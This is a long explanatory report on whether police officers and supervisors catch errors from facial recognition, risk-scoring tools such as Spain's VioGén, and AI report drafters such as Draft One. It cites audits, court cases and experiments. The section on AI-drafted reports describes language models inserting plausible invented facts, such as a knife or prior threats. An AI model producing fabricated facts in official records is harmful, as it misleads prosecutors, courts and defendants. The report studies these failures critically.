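Live facial recognition gives officers a better opportunity to check a match, because the person is in front of them. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares them with a watchlist. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

In the Metropolitan Police's early trials, officers were poor judges of facial recognition alerts. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six deployments and published their findings in 2019. Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts as not credible and decided to act on the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 were not the person on the watchlist. If all 16 rejected alerts were also wrong, officers screened out 16 of 30 errors, or about half. Nobody could confirm that the rejected alerts were wrong, because officers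 had not stopped those people.

False alerts now seem to be much rarer. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests following deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, according to its report *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The system falsely flagged ten people in that period, eight of them Black, and police arrested none of the ten, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely, and the proportion who were Black also depends on who walked past the cameras.

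According to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke briefly to the other six. So looking at the alert prevented at most four mistaken stops. Officers discovered the other six errors during the stops, when they could learn things that were not in the picture. A wrongly flagged pedestrian can show a bank card or a driver's license on the spot, but Kimberlee Williams had no chance to do so before a judge issued the warrant.

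In February 2024, facial recognition software matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers asked Thompson to prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in the High Court and lost in April 2026. *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) held that the policy set clear enough limits on where police may use the cameras and whom they may look for.

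The claimants argued that the September 2024 policy, which was introduced after Thompson's stop, left police too much discretion over deployments. The court was not deciding whether officers judge alerts well, and an officer can follow a lawful deployment policy and still misjudge an alert.

The latest deployments produced too few errors to show how often officers would catch a false match. In a trial by London's rail police, the system scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). The Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, for six months. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people (SC Media, 2026, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*). The force plans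 to install such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, has audited several forces' use of facial recognition. These audits concern data protection, so a force could do well in them without knowing how many false matches its staff catch. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the regulator made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part.

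### Detroit's rules

Detroit agreed to much more specific rules in June 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit and paid him $300,000. The police now need independent evidence, such as phone location data or DNA, before they put someone identified by facial recognition in a photo lineup, and a supervisor must confirm that they have it. They also may not seek an arrest warrant based only on a match followed by a lineup, the sequence that led to the arrests of Williams and Woodruff.

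The settlement also changed the lineup. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect now shows the photos one at a time, which should make it harder for a witness to settle on whichever of the six people looks most like the culprit. The suspect's photo must also be different from the one the software found, since a chance likeness in one picture may disappear in another.

These rules still depend on officers following them. In St. Louis, the detectives brought in a third officer to run Gatlin's lineup impartially, but one of the detectives interfered anyway. Detroit's rule is easier to audit because it requires specific evidence before the lineup starts. An auditor can look in the case file for location data or DNA results and compare the dates. A requirement for "further investigation" is harder to check because it could mean almost anything, including the lineup. The supervisor's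 approval is less reassuring, because supervisors in New York rarely rejected unlawful stops.

Police must also disclose that they ran a search, how good the probe image was, how old the matching photo was, and whether the database held other photos of the same person that the software failed to match. Those missed photos are useful evidence for the defense because if the database held three photos of a suspect and the software matched only one, the likeness may be an accident of lighting or angle.

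Under the settlement, Detroit has to audit its searches back to 2017 and alert prosecutors if it finds other arrests with little evidence beyond a match. The department was already unusual in sending weekly reports on its searches to an oversight board. It had averaged more than 100 searches a year, and about half produced possible matches. But according to The New York Times, at the time of the settlement the department recorded only whether a search produced a lead, not whether the lead proved correct. Its figures therefore could not show how many wrong matches detectives had caught, or whether they had corroborated the rest.

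As the rules took effect, Franklin Hayes, the deputy police chief, said he was confident that the new practices would prevent misidentifications, except perhaps in cases such as identical twins. To test that prediction, auditors would need to examine every lineup and warrant request that followed a match. Counting wrongful arrests would take too long, since only three were publicly known in Detroit before the settlement.

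Indiana law includes a similar bar on lineups. The ACLU wants Montgomery County to go further and stop counting either a lineup or a detective's own comparison of photos as independent evidence. That would have blocked the warrant for Kimberlee Williams, since the detective had little other evidence. It might also have helped Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother whom US Marshals arrested in July 2025 on a warrant from North Dakota. A Fargo detective had decided that a photo of her looked like the suspect in security footage of a bank fraud. She is suing for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

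### If the fault is human

James White, Detroit's police chief at the time of the settlement, blamed the city's wrongful arrests on "human error" and said his officers had relied too heavily on the leads. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* likewise argued that the police usually make the mistakes, and that the software is, if anything, "too good at its job".

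Human mistakes account for much of the error in these cases. The software ranked eight photos above Robert Williams's, but a trained analyst chose his. The software identified Vernau correctly. The New Jersey police had DNA evidence and disregarded it. But the software also contributes to the error when it returns an innocent look-alike, and nobody knows how often that happens in police work. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that no independent tests had measured the software's accuracy with the poor images and human selection that police typically use.

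Departments justify using imperfect software by saying that an investigator will check the result. If White is right that investigators' judgment is what fails, that check offers little protection. More accurate software would produce fewer wrong leads, but it wouldn't fix investigators' judgment, and detectives who rarely saw a wrong lead would have even less reason to doubt the next one.

Louis Kelly, the prosecutor in Florence, takes the opposite view and says that officers must be allowed "to use common sense". Common sense is a reasonable guide to whether an alibi is plausible, but not to whether two photos of strangers show the same person, because people are bad at telling apart unfamiliar faces that look alike. Departments could measure how often their own reviewers make this mistake by mixing known look-alikes into their work and counting how many they wrongly accept as matches.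 Without such a test, departments have to rely mainly on the requirement for other evidence to catch false matches.

Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, concludes that police have proved unable or unwilling to investigate matches properly, and that cities should ban them from using the technology. More than 20 jurisdictions had done so by April 2024. The main evidence against his view is that police can corroborate matches when they make the effort. After the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, federal investigators used facial recognition to help find suspects, but they also collected phone location data and social media posts, and the cases produced more than 1,200 convictions. A detective with many check fraud cases has far less time for each one, which makes it tempting to rely on the match alone.

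## Do officers override risk scores?

Spanish police keep the risk level that VioGén calculates in about 95% of partner-violence cases. They may do so because they trust the software blindly, as critics conclude from this figure, or because nearly every score is right. In research that tests or interviews officers directly, many question predictions and some ignore them.

### How VioGén sets a risk level

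VioGén assigns a woman one of five risk levels based on her weighted score on a questionnaire, which had 35 indicators in the 2019 version. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which was done without access to the system's data, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version of the questionnaire. The shares in the table are from 2021, when police were already using a newer one.

| Risk level | Total score | Share of active cases, 2021 |
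|---|---|---|
| Unappreciated | Up to 9.353 | 45.30% |
| Low | Up to 21.886 | 41.82% |
| Medium | Up to 34.715 | 12.02% |
| High | Up to 45.284 | 0.83% |
| Extreme | Above 45.284 | 0.02% |

A single answer can change a woman's risk level. A total of 21 puts her at low risk, but one more indicator with a hypothetical weight of 1.5 would raise her to medium. At the lowest levels, police mainly make follow-up calls. At higher levels, they patrol near her home and track the aggressor's movements, and at the extreme level they guard her around the clock.

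The designers wanted cut-offs that would leave few false negatives at the bottom, put most grave cases near the top, and match the spread of cases to the resources available for protection. An officer who accepts a level therefore also accepts a decision about how much protection the police can provide.

Since 2019, the software has made a second calculation, the H scale, which checks for signs of lethal violence. It rechecks cases first rated unappreciated, low or medium and raises some of them to medium or high, so the software now makes some of the corrections that would otherwise fall to the officer.

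### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

According to the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), the Interior Ministry's manual for officers, police may raise the automatic risk score when they have information that justifies it, but they may not lower it. The officer's check can therefore correct only scores that are too low. This is a reasonable choice if a missed danger can lead to a death and a false alarm takes up police time.

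Officers have lowered a risk level at least once, though. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the algorithm rated a woman at low risk and Civil Guard officers lowered the rating to "unappreciated" without making further inquiries. The case led Spain's National Court to rule against the Interior Ministry in 2020.

This appears to be the case of Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband killed her near Seville in 2016, about a month after she reported him. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* attributes her "negligible" rating to VioGén. A judge cited that rating when refusing her a restraining order. If the two accounts describe the same case, the software had rated her risk higher than the officers did, and the officers made the final error.

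The acceptance rates and outcomes discussed here all predate the 2025 change of protocol, so they can't show how officers use VioGén's successor.

### Where the 95% comes from

Eticas takes the 95% figure from a 2014 study by Jorge Zurita Bayona. He was close to the system. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book about it by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, lists him as a collaborator. The figure is therefore unlikely to be a critic's exaggeration, but the ministry has since rewritten the form and added the H scale. Officials also told The New York Times in 2024 that police accept about 95% of scores, but the newspaper gives no date or sample for that number.

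At one point the audit restates 95% of cases as 95% of officers, which is a different claim. In one force, every officer might raise one case in 20. In another, a tenth of officers, perhaps the specialists, might raise half of their cases while the rest raise none. Both forces would report 95%, but the second would have a serious problem that the first does not.

The figure also misses overrides that officers make through the form itself. Because they fill it in themselves, they can mark a doubtful indicator as present, or leave it out, to get the level they think is right. In *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) cites research by Robinson and by Hannah-Moffat and colleagues in which offender managers used their control over the data in this way. If Spanish officers do the same, the system records their decisions as acceptance. They could also lower a level this way, despite the rule.

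Officers also have practical reasons not to raise a low score. Moving a woman from low to medium means reassessing her risk every 30 days instead of every 60, and may require patrols. A police union says that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. The audit cites research suggesting that officers relied on the automatic result more as the pandemic added to their workload, but gives no figures.

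### What happened to women with low scores

Interior Ministry figures published in 2024 show that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported being harmed again. These are real rates because they follow everyone rated at a given level. A low score does not mean no risk. Judging whether 14% is too high would require the rate for women at medium risk and above, and police protection would have reduced that rate.

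Even so, the figures show a limit to what overrides could have achieved. Spain had 92,000 active cases in 2024, 83% of them at the two lowest levels. If the 8% and 14% rates apply to those women, roughly 8,000 would report further harm, or about 9% of all active cases. If officers change only 5% of scores, they can't reach all of these women even if every change is correct. Many of these attacks were also impossible to foresee.

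The New York Times examined Spanish judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after police had scored their risk with VioGén, and found that 55 of them (56%) had been rated negligible or low risk. The count leaves out all the women with the same scores who survived, so it doesn't show how often VioGén was wrong. The two lowest levels hold most of the women, so they would probably contain many of the deaths even if each woman there were much safer than women at higher levels.

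A rough calculation makes the figure look better for the tool. If the two lowest levels held 83% of cases and 56% of deaths, the higher levels held 17% of cases and 44% of deaths. A woman at the higher levels was then nearly four times as likely to be killed:

(44 ÷ 17) ÷ (56 ÷ 83) ≈ 3.8

The calculation combines a caseload from 2024 with deaths from reports published between 2010 and 2022, and the 98 cases are not a random sample. Protection may also have prevented some deaths at the higher levels, which would make the true difference larger. The ministry objects to the homicide count because some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and in others the killer was a different partner. But it has declined to release the scores of all 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007, which would allow a better calculation.

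Homicide is also so rare that no officer could reliably correct the software's predictions of it. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues estimate that about 16 women a year are killed after entering VioGén, and that the H scale would flag at most 13 of them. In 2024, nearly 11,000 cases a month carried that flag. Treating every flag as a prediction of murder would produce more than 800 false alarms for each correct one.

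Individual cases better show what an override would have required. In January 2022, police near Madrid accepted a low risk score for Lobna Hemid, whose husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. He killed her seven weeks later. Neighbors said police had not interviewed them, nor had they interviewed administrators at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble. The officers may have had little evidence against the score because they hadn't looked for it, which would be a failure of investigation more than automation bias.

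The later handling of the case was closer to automation bias. Hemid's husband ignored a restraining order, moved to within 500 meters of her home and kept threatening her, according to family and friends. Her brother-in-law said that when he asked her lawyer for help, he was told the police would do nothing because of the low score. The decision still seemed to rest on the old score, even though there was new evidence by then.

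In Castellón in 2018, a woman had recorded her husband saying, "We will all end up dead and me in jail". An officer entered her answers and reported a low risk, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). Partly because of that rating, a judge refused to bar the husband from seeing their two daughters, and he killed the girls seven months later. If the officer heard the recording, they had reason to raise the risk level. The form also did not properly assess the risk to children until it was revised in 2019.

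### Which overrides help

Judging whether officers are a useful check requires knowing which scores they changed. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 women and rates 100 of them too low. The table compares four invented police forces.

| Officers' behavior | Scores kept | Low scores rightly raised | Correct scores wrongly raised | Wrong levels at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never change a score | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
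| Raise 50, mostly with good reason | 95% | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| Raise 50 at random | 95% | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Raise 200 at random | 80% | 20 | 180 | 260 |

The second and third forces have the same acceptance rate, but the second corrects nearly half of the tool's mistakes, while the third adds more mistakes than it removes. The fourth looks the most independent but makes the most errors. Most of its errors give women protection they don't need, which is less serious than leaving a woman in danger, but it still underprotects 80 women, compared with 55 in the second force.

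Spain could test whether officers spot real danger by comparing women whose risk levels officers raised with those left at the original level. If the raised group suffered more new violence despite the protection that a higher level brings, that would be good evidence that officers chose well. If it didn't, the result would be unclear, because the protection might have prevented some violence.

In a better test, specialists would reassess a random sample of files without seeing the score or the officer's decision, much as New York's court monitor rechecks police stops. They could then count how many scores were too low and how many of those the officer had raised. The specialists would make mistakes too, but their mistakes would not depend on what the software had recommended.

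### A Dutch experiment with a mock algorithm

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch street-level officers up to three written scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each one, a mock AI system predicted the suspects' escape routes and recommended one of two places to intercept them.

Only one of the two places fitted what officers had told the researchers in interviews. In the robbery, for example, that place was near a highway, because robbers of cash machines usually flee by fast car. The researchers randomly varied which place the system recommended and whether it gave a reason. Officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7 and chose where to go.

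| Advice | Trust without an explanation | Trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the expected judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Agreed with it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice they agreed with more, a statistically significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference. Officers were also more likely to follow advice they trusted.

In Selten and colleagues' study, officers trusted advice less when it contradicted the expected judgment, but their trust in it still averaged nearly 5, well above the midpoint of 4. The study's conclusion that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought therefore goes too far.

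Trust ratings also don't reveal whether the advice changed anyone's mind. The published article leaves out a group of officers who received no recommendation, but Selten (2021), in *Can explainable AI mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms*, the master's thesis behind it, includes them. Their choices show where officers would have gone without advice:

- In the burglary, they split evenly between the two places, so there was no clear professional judgment for the system to contradict.
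- In the robbery, they clearly preferred the expected place, and contrary advice had no significant effect.
- In the stabbing, only 8% chose the unexpected place. When the system recommended it without giving a reason, significantly more officers went there.

Contrary advice therefore changed officers' choices in one of the two scenarios that properly tested it, one where their preference was strong. When Selten combined all three scenarios, only advice that matched officers' preferences had a significant effect, and he concluded that officers are more prone to confirmation bias than to automation bias. But the combined result includes the burglary scenario, where there was little to contradict. Each scenario also had only about two dozen officers per type of advice, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

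The explanations were short statements, for example that robbers often flee by highway. Officers already knew this, and it gave them no way to check whether the system was right about these particular robbers. Explanations that reveal an error, such as a wrong address or an old conviction counted twice, might work better.

The scenarios also had no correct answer, so the experiment measured whether officers agreed with the advice, not whether they could catch mistakes. Time pressure is a main cause of automation bias, and officers answering an online survey didn't face the time pressure of a real pursuit. They were new to the system, and might question it less after years of using a tool that is usually right.

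### Selective trust

Selective trust means following a tool when it agrees with what the user already believes and rejecting it when it doesn't. In its pure form it makes the tool pointless, even though it sounds healthier than automation bias. Suppose an officer and a tool each sort 100 cases into high and low risk, and they disagree about 20. The officer accepts the 80 scores that match and overrides the other 20, so all 100 decisions are the same ones the officer would have made alone.

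This is an improvement only if the officer is right more often than the tool in the 20 cases where they disagree. The 80 cases where they agree are no safer than before, because an officer who shares the tool's mistake has no reason to correct it. For example, if both underestimate the risk of stalking without physical violence, the tool will give a victim of such stalking a low score and the officer will leave it unchanged.

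Ujué Agudo, a Spanish psychologist, has tested how people respond to a risk tool for prisoners. She told AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* that the tool's wrong answers make people doubt themselves and eventually change their judgment, rather than follow the tool blindly. She also found that people choosing between low, medium and high tend to pick medium. An officer who does this may raise a low score to medium without any particular evidence of danger.

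### Questioning scores in an English force

Marciniak interviewed seven members of a medium-sized English police force in 2018 about software that ranks suspects and offenders. The software multiplies a prediction of reoffending by a harm score, in which a murder scores 100 and a burglary 40. Users can see both the prediction and the harm score, and can open the case files behind them.

This access let them find errors. A chief inspector described a woman who appeared on the force's most-wanted list because police had arrested her, along with more than 20 others, in a murder inquiry. Nobody charged her, but the arrest raised her score, even though the developers had meant to count only convictions and cases still before the courts. Officers looked at the records and removed her from the list.

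The software also helped police correct a misjudgment. Officers who attended a dispute between two brothers had missed how dangerous one of them might be. A high score prompted a colleague to look again, and that brother's history led the force to put much stronger safeguards in place.

Officers found it harder to notice scores that were too low, because they filter the list and start with the highest-ranked names, so they may never look closely at someone near the bottom. A detective recalled a woman who received threats in the post and was later stabbed. The threats had escalated quickly and there were no earlier offences to count, so the software did not show the danger clearly. Spain's rule allows officers to correct only scores that are too low, but officers in the English force were best placed to find scores that were too high.

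Officers also worried about being blamed. The chief inspector feared being asked after an incident, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" This worry gives officers a reason to examine high scores, but it also makes dismissing a high score riskier than accepting it, because an officer can blame the software for a mistaken score but has to defend ignoring a correct one.

The seven interviewees were unusually keen users, and the manager in charge of introducing the software had put them forward. They described their own conduct, and Marciniak did not count how often they changed a decision. Even they knew only in general terms how the system produced its scores, although the same platform offered an explanation. The chief inspector accepted a list of high-risk people but could then deal with perhaps the top one or two, whom he chose by "gut instinct".

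### A Basque tool that needs more overrides

How often officers should override a tool depends on how often it is wrong. The Basque police use their own partner violence questionnaire, EPV-R, which has 20 questions and a maximum score of 48. As in the rest of Spain, officers can raise the result but not lower it.

The original version of the tool missed more than half of the severe cases in its developers' own data. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) reanalyzed published results for 1,081 men, 269 of whom had committed severe violence. At the proposed cut-off of 10 points, the tool identified 48% of the severe cases (about 129) and wrongly flagged 18% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 73.1%, slightly worse than the 75.1% it would have scored by classifying every case as non-severe.

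About 806 of the men fell below the cut-off, including the 140 missed cases. To correct every missed case, officers would have to raise about 17% of low results. If they kept 95% of the low results, they would leave most of the mistakes in place. The revised version weights some answers more heavily, but the developers did not publish how well it performed, so the right override rate for the current tool is unknown.

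The Basque police do not actively record how often officers override the tool's risk level, according to Oskar Fernandez, a chief inspector who developed the force's case platform. He told AlgorithmWatch that officers "normally increase" the level. Basque officers may be much more willing to disagree with their tool than officers elsewhere in Spain, but without a record, supervisors can't learn from the disagreements and designers can't find out which questions fail.

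### Ignoring the prediction

Human oversight can also fail because officers stop using a tool. Three studies cited by Marciniak (Ratcliffe and colleagues, Brayne and Christin, and Sandhu and Fussey) found that officers may resist software that predicts where crime is likely because they doubt its accuracy and appropriateness. Marciniak also cites Waardenburg and colleagues, who found that intelligence analysts largely abandoned automated predictions because police managers wanted reasons for targeting an area. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores* that child-welfare caseworkers likewise disregarded mid-range scores.

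Ignoring a poor prediction does no harm, and an officer who knows the area may be right to do it. But officers who ignore every prediction aren't checking the tool, because they reject its good predictions along with the bad. They also make the tool hard to evaluate. If patrols rarely go to the places marked on a map, a trial will find little effect on crime however accurate the map is. Camera trials have the same problem when officers leave their cameras off.

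Observers can easily miss that officers aren't using risk scores, because the department still has the software and officers still have the final say. A low acceptance rate can then be mistaken for independent judgment.

### The designers' reply

VioGén's designers argue that its critics forget what came before it. Antonio Pueyo, a psychology professor who joined the project, told The New York Times that investigations used to be "based on the experience of the policeman". A woman attacked late at night might meet a young officer who had handled few such cases. With VioGén, that officer asks the same questions as an experienced one, and the same answers produce the same risk level.

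They also say people should judge the system by how well it predicts new assaults, not homicides. A 2017 study by the psychologist Juan José López Ossorio, who helped create VioGén, and his team put VioGén's "area under the curve" between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who is attacked again has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who isn't. A coin toss would score 0.5, so VioGén does better than chance but still ranks between 20% and 34% of such pairs wrongly.

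According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Police training, court orders and women's willingness to report have probably changed since then too, so the whole decline can't be due to VioGén. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such tools, described VioGén in 2020 as among the best available, but later said its effectiveness remained unclear.

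The claim about consistency is stronger, but it applies only after the officer has filled in the form. A woman in southern Spain told The New York Times that she repeatedly got low scores because she was afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything, and knew some of them personally. Her level rose to extreme only after she worked with a specialist lawyer. More than 80% of the women interviewed for Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reported problems with the questionnaire. Officers' skill and judgment still affect the score during the interview, but a supervisor who sees only the score can't detect their effect.

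Eticas wants officers to add a written justification to each score. Agudo proposes that people state their own decision before they see the software's. If Spanish officers recorded their own risk level before seeing the score, the ministry could compare their judgment, the software's and the final decision with what later happened to the women. It would also learn in how many of the 95% the officer had already reached the same answer.

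## Do officers and sergeants correct reports drafted by AI?

Experienced officers miss many errors when they correct prepared drafts. Supervisors rate AI-assisted reports as less accurate than conventional ones but approve them about as often. No one knows how many errors officers fix in ordinary work, partly because Axon designed Draft One, the most popular tool for drafting police reports, not to keep its first drafts.

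Checking a draft report takes more work than checking a risk score. An officer can accept or change a score in one step, but a report may contain dozens of statements, any of which could be wrong. Prosecutors use these reports to decide charges and negotiate pleas. Nearly all American convictions come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main account used to resolve a case, as Fradella and White (2026) point out in *AI is writing police reports*.

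### From camera audio to signed report

An officer using Draft One selects a body-worn camera video, the software transcribes the audio, and a large language model turns the transcript into a first-person narrative in the usual format of a police report, according to the ACLU (2024). Two human checks follow. The officer edits and signs the narrative, then a sergeant reads the report and either approves it or sends it back.

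The officer checking a draft was at the scene, so they can compare it with their memory and replay the recording if they are unsure. The sergeant usually wasn't there. They can judge whether the report is clear and gives legal grounds for an arrest, but they can't tell whether a plausible statement is true without watching the video, which supervisors in several cities rarely did.

Draft One does not analyze the video, so its drafts leave out anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, had this problem when they tried the tool, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. The deputy chief said it occurred when officers "saw something but didn't say it."

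Missing facts are harder to catch than false ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, distinguishes false statements (errors of commission) from missing facts (errors of omission). A reader can check a false statement against the record, but nothing in the text points to a missing fact, so the reader can find it only by redoing the work. An officer who remembers the scene can notice some omissions without doing that, but a sergeant who wasn't there can't.

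Software that also analyzes the picture could fill some of these gaps, but it makes mistakes of its own. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested several such systems on 27 published British police recordings. The footage did not support 13.6% of the events reported by the best overall system, which also credited 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. The test was deliberately hard, with many severe incidents and edited releases, so ordinary footage might produce fewer errors. Mustafa and Husain proposed that a person check the output but did not test how well this would work.

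### Ninety-two supervisors and 80 reports

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2026), in *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report*, tested the sergeant's check in a triple-blind experiment. Their 92 reviewers ranked sergeant or above and had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The reviewers made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomized trial. Officers had used Draft One, an AI tool, for 20 of the reports, but the reviewers did not know which ones.

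| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Telling AI-assisted reports from conventional ones | No better than a coin toss |
| Overall quality rating | No difference found |
| Accuracy rating | Lower for AI-assisted reports (p = 0.038) |
| Approval | About 22% for both kinds |

Adams told the ACLU that the difference in accuracy would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this is a little over a third of a standard deviation. The two kinds of report would still overlap so much that a randomly chosen AI-assisted report would be rated more accurate than a randomly chosen conventional one about 40% of the time.

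The statistical evidence for this difference is moderate. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.038). But the reviewers rated six qualities, including clarity, completeness and usefulness, which makes at least one chance result more likely. If the six ratings were independent and AI affected none of them, the probability that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold would be about 26%.

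Adams and colleagues also point out that AI-assisted reports came out lower on all six qualities. If each were a separate coin toss, the chance of all six landing the same way would be:

2 × (½)⁶ ≈ 0.031

The ratings are unlikely to be independent. A reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities at once, so six low ratings may reflect one bad impression.

The ratings also measure how accurate the reports seemed to readers, which could differ from the number of errors in them. Officers had presumably edited the AI drafts before submitting them. If the AI-assisted reports really were less accurate, the officers' own check had not made them as accurate as reports written without AI.

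### What a 22% approval rate says about the sergeant's check

These reviewers refused to approve nearly four out of five reports. Adams and colleagues note that the approval rate matches earlier estimates of how often real reports pass on the first attempt. By contrast, New York's supervisors found only 2% of stops unlawful in late 2025.

But a reviewer can be strict without catching false statements. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 100 reports contain a false statement, and a sergeant approves 22 of the 100 for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. About four of the false reports will be approved immediately. The sergeant will return the other 16, but if the comments are about wording or missing legal detail, the officers will fix only those problems and resubmit the reports with the false statements still in them.

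Sergeants have good reasons to return some reports even when they contain no false statements. An article in the trade publication Police1 describes a sergeant who sends back a well-written report because it lacks "the articulation required for court". This standard is useful for checking legal reasoning, but a fluent draft could meet it with an invented fact.

Reviewers may have considered accuracy even though they approved both kinds of report at the same rate. If approval had depended entirely on how accurate a report seemed, the drop in accuracy ratings would have lowered the approval rate from 22% to about 13%. The experiment could have missed a drop of that size. If reviewers read both kinds of report in proportion to their numbers, only about 90 of the 354 evaluations were of AI-assisted reports, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

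Adams and colleagues blame the standards that supervisors apply. The reviewers rated AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from a tool that uses only a transcript, but approved them just as often. The AI-assisted reports also had longer words and were harder to read, but the reviewers' ratings did not reflect this. The researchers recommend retraining supervisors to consider what quality means in a document that non-specialists will read, and say that departments shouldn't rely on supervisors to recognize AI writing.

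The ACLU was more positive about the reviewers and concluded that AI prose had not misled experienced police managers. The accuracy ratings partly support this. But a sergeant's doubts protect a defendant only if the sergeant questions the report, and the approval rates show no sign that sergeants did.

Supervisors' general impressions of the tool are even less reliable. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed patrol officers and supervisors after a randomized trial in one police agency for *Writing at the speed of hype*. The supervisors thought reports had become noticeably better and more complete. In the blind experiment, however, other supervisors found no overall improvement and rated AI-assisted reports as less complete. The surveyed supervisors may have expected a new tool to help, or the polished writing may have impressed them.

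### Planted errors at Carnegie Mellon

A 2025 research project at Carnegie Mellon University tested the officer's check more directly. Its organizer describes the work in the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

The researchers first produced police reports with three kinds of generative AI and found material inaccuracies. In one assault case, the AI was given the fact that the victim had not gone to a medical facility, but no reason for it. The AI wrote that the victim had refused to go, which a defense lawyer could use to argue that the injuries were minor.

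They then gave experienced police officers prewritten reports to correct. The reports contained invented facts, omissions, and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. An error like that could change the charge or make an officer's use of force look justified.

The organizer does not give the number of officers or the share of errors they missed, so we can't calculate a rate. The organizer also stresses that this was a university exercise and that the officers had no training in editing AI-generated text. Training might improve their performance, especially if it covered the mistakes AI tends to make.

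Officers may do better or worse in ordinary work. The reports in the exercise were already written, so officers probably could not check them against their own memory of an incident. A patrol officer who had faced an unarmed man would be more likely to notice a knife in the draft. But the researchers had asked these officers to make corrections, while an officer at the end of a shift may have other reports to finish and assume the draft is right.

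### Absurd errors and plausible ones

The best-known mistake in an AI-drafted police report was a harmless one from Heber City, Utah, where a draft said an officer had turned into a frog. Police were testing report-writing software, and a camera had picked up the sound of Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* from a television. Sergeant Rick Keel said the department had learned "the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). The department kept using AI and added more review.

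Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, described a more worrying error, in which an "otherwise excellent report" mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. If an officer testifies that such a report is accurate, defense lawyers can prove the officer wrong and could raise the mistake for years whenever that officer testifies again. "The consequences will be devastating for the case, the community and the officer," the prosecutors wrote in a memo quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The prosecutors decided not to accept any narratives written with AI assistance.

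Fradella and White describe another plausible mistake that Draft One made in an Australian test. It wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the footage she said there were "no threats or anything like that". An officer caught the error, but police were testing the tool on a past case, so this is weak evidence of what officers catch in daily use.

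These errors differ in what a reader needs to know to spot them.

| False statement | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The officer turned into a frog | Common sense |
| An absent officer was at the scene | Memory of the incident, or dispatch records |
| The victim refused to go to a medical facility | Memory of the conversation, or the audio |
| The suspect was holding a knife | Memory of the encounter, or the video |
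| Someone had threatened the woman's life | Memory of the conversation, or the audio |

A sergeant who has only the report can reliably catch the frog error. For the other four errors, the sergeant must either rely on the officer to have checked properly or consult another record.

This also makes it risky to judge a tool by the mistakes people notice. Departments will hear about absurd errors because they are easy to find and make good stories, but a plausible error that nobody catches leads to no complaint or correction. A department that knows only about the errors its officers caught could conclude that they catch nearly everything.

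### Placeholders and signatures

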